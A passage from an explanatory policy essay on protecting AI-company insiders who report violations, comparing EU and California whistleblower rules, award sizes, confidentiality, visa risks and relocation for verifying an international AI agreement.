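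People with a professional connection to an AI provider can report to the EU's AI Office through an anonymous inbox, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office acknowledges reports within seven working days and normally gives feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation was due to cover reports about the AI Act from August 2, 2026. The Commission began enforcing the act the same day, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

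Few figures exist on how many people use these laws. California's Attorney General must publish anonymized information about employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027. The European Commission describes its reporting tool but does not say how many reports it has received.

None of these laws was written for an international agreement. SB 53 names the Attorney General and federal authorities as recipients of reports, so an engineer in San Francisco who contacted a foreign inspector might have no protection. She may be able to report an American company through the EU tool, but a European court would find it hard to save her job in California. The treaty proposals concentrate on asylum and travel documents, but company staff would benefit more from a rule that treats a report to the verification body like a report to their own government.

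### What an award would be worth

California pays no awards under SB 53. If it paid the same 10 to 30 percent as the SEC, a whistleblower whose report led to the largest penalty for a single violation, $1 million, would receive between $100,000 and $300,000.

Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year and would lose $2 million in shares, about as much as Kokotajlo risked, if the company fired her. She expects to spend a year looking for an equivalent job, so dismissal would cost her $2.4 million. If the chance of dismissal is 50 percent, her expected loss is $1.2 million. In Dey and colleagues' data, a slightly higher share of internal complainants, 56 percent, said their employers fired them.

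Now give her a 30 percent chance of the largest award:

30% × $300,000 = $90,000

She would report only if exposing the violation were worth more than $1.11 million to her. The table compares this award with other kinds of help.

| Help offered | Expected net loss |
|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million |
| 30% chance of the largest award | $1.11 million |
| Confidentiality that cuts the chance of dismissal to 10% | $240,000 |
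| A fund that replaces 80% of her losses if she is fired | $240,000 |
| Both confidentiality and the fund | $48,000 |
| Relocation with $100,000 in living support | $2.3 million |

Relocation is the worst option in this calculation because it makes a possible job loss certain. This holds even if we assume that she finds equally well-paid work abroad within a year and doesn't mind leaving her friends and family.

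The figures are invented, but relocation would do badly under many other assumptions too. If she were certain to lose her job even if she stayed, staying would cost her $2.4 million and moving $2.3 million. With the fund, she would lose only $480,000.

Replacing 80 percent of her losses would cost the fund $1.92 million, less than the average SEC award in fiscal 2026. The fund would have to check her evidence before paying, or employees who expected to be laid off might invent violations, as in the Hamburg experiment.

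Confidentiality can't protect the value of her shares. If her report reduced the company's value by 10 percent, she would lose $200,000 on her $2 million in shares, even if nobody learned that she had reported. Selling the shares before the news became public might be insider trading. Probably few of the employees in the earlier studies had so much of their wealth tied to the employer they reported.

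### When a breach brings no fine

A larger maximum penalty would make the award more attractive. If California had kept the original $10 million maximum, the largest award would have been $3 million. A 30 percent chance of receiving it would have been worth $900,000, three-quarters of the researcher's expected loss. Under the actual law, the penalty for a single violation wouldn't exceed the SEC's $1 million threshold.

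A higher maximum would not help if the authorities impose no penalty. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk unless the company has also broken the law. An insider whose report prevented a disaster could therefore receive no reward.

The EU's penalties are much larger. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for providers of general-purpose AI models, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The EU offers insiders no share of these fines, and even if it did, the award would be hard to predict. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it raises questions with the company. If the company then fixed the problem, the public could benefit, but there might be no fine for the insider to share.

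A fixed sum for information that the authority can verify, or payment for what the reporter loses, would avoid this problem.

Percentage awards make more sense for chip smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would create a whistleblower program like the SEC's for violations of US chip export controls. Civil penalties for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a $10 million shipment could lead to a $20 million fine and an award of $2 million to $6 million.

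A reward of that size would be life-changing for a freight agent or warehouse worker, who has no valuable shares to lose. Payment would depend on American authorities collecting the fine, which is difficult when the smuggler is a shell company abroad. Tips about smuggled chips would also help to enforce an AI agreement, because an undeclared datacenter needs a supply of them.

### How AI staff differ from the people in the studies

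Most AI employees have broken no law, so they are closer to Italy's witnesses of justice than to its collaborators. Inspectors may find them more believable than accomplices. But they can get into legal trouble while collecting evidence. An American law protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't clearly cover reports of dangers that are still legal, and the officials it names are American, so it wouldn't protect disclosures to an international inspector. An engineer who copied a training log for the verification body would need legal help, or a treaty that extended this immunity.

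An AI agreement could make it clearer what counts as a violation. An employee can recognize an undeclared datacenter, or a training run above a fixed limit, more easily than she can estimate whether a model might kill more than 50 people. Bans on particular kinds of research would be less clear, because two honest engineers could disagree about whether an experiment was banned or was ordinary work to make an existing product cheaper.

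Insiders who report violations may also be easy to identify. Hundreds of people help build a major model, but perhaps only 20 know that a run broke the rules, and only four of them can open the log that proves it. If inspectors quote the log, the company can narrow its search to those four. LawAI warns that companies will probably be able to identify people who use the anonymous internal channel required by SB 53, especially if they limit who has access to it. The law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them.

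Confidentiality would then protect the researcher in the example much less than the table suggests. If the company fired one of the four suspects at random, her chance of dismissal would be 25 percent and her expected loss would be $600,000. Inspectors could protect her by finding the same fact in records that more people can see, or by confirming it during a routine visit. They should try this before they confront the company with anything she gave them.

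AI companies also restrict access to internal information to keep secrets from rivals and foreign spies. Their access controls record who opened which file, so they can also expose an insider who reports a violation. Large awards might lead managers to tell their staff even less, as in Nan and Zheng's model.

AI researchers probably have better job prospects elsewhere than most of the whistleblowers in the earlier studies did. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, about nine months after xAI fired him. But he is one prominent person, and a nonprofit job may not replace shares in a fast-growing company. Other AI companies may also hesitate to hire someone who reported an employer. More importantly, an agreement that halted much AI development would eliminate many of the jobs researchers could move to, so their current prospects may make reporting look safer than it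 would be under the agreement.

Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas tied to their employer, so losing a job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. A worker on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled employees, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Relators in Dey and colleagues' data took more than a year on average to start a new job. An AI researcher might find one much faster, but if she has children in school and is waiting for permanent residence, the deadline gives her a strong reason to keep quiet.

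Moving to a third country would solve her immigration problem but uproot her family. A residence permit where she already lives would be much better. The US S visa is a precedent: it lets a limited number of foreigners stay because they have important information about criminal organizations or terrorism. A similar visa for AI insiders should let them work for any employer and not depend on whether the case ends in a fine.

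### Who would want to move

| Insider | Main fear | Most useful help |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen working for an American company | Losing a job and shares | Confidentiality and income replacement |
| Researcher whose visa depends on the employer | Having to leave the country | A residence permit where she lives |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Losing work across the industry | Legal protection and income replacement |
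| Employee who copied documents | A lawsuit or prosecution | A lawyer and legal immunity |
| Freight agent who exposes chip smugglers | Threats from the smugglers | An award and, if the threats are serious, relocation |
| Employee with family under a government that backs the project | Prison, or harm to relatives | Relocation with the whole family |

Most staff at the leading American and European AI companies are in the first four rows. If they behave like the people in earlier studies, a relocation offer would produce only a few extra reports. Many would have no reason to accept it. Advertising asylum to engineers in California could even make reporting seem more dangerous than it is.

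Income replacement and legal protection are more promising. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos estimated that fully removing the risk of job loss would increase safety complaints by about 37 percent. The effect on AI staff could be smaller, because they may also have millions of dollars in shares to lose. It could also be larger, because a few of them know about much greater dangers. The AIWI survey could provide some evidence if it asked staff which kinds of help would change their minds about reporting.

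Relocation would matter more if governments became closely involved in private AI projects. SB 53 already excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a company moved its most advanced work into a classified program, its engineers could face prosecution for revealing facts they can legally report today. They would then be in a similar position to staff on a state project, and some might need to leave the country before they could safely report.
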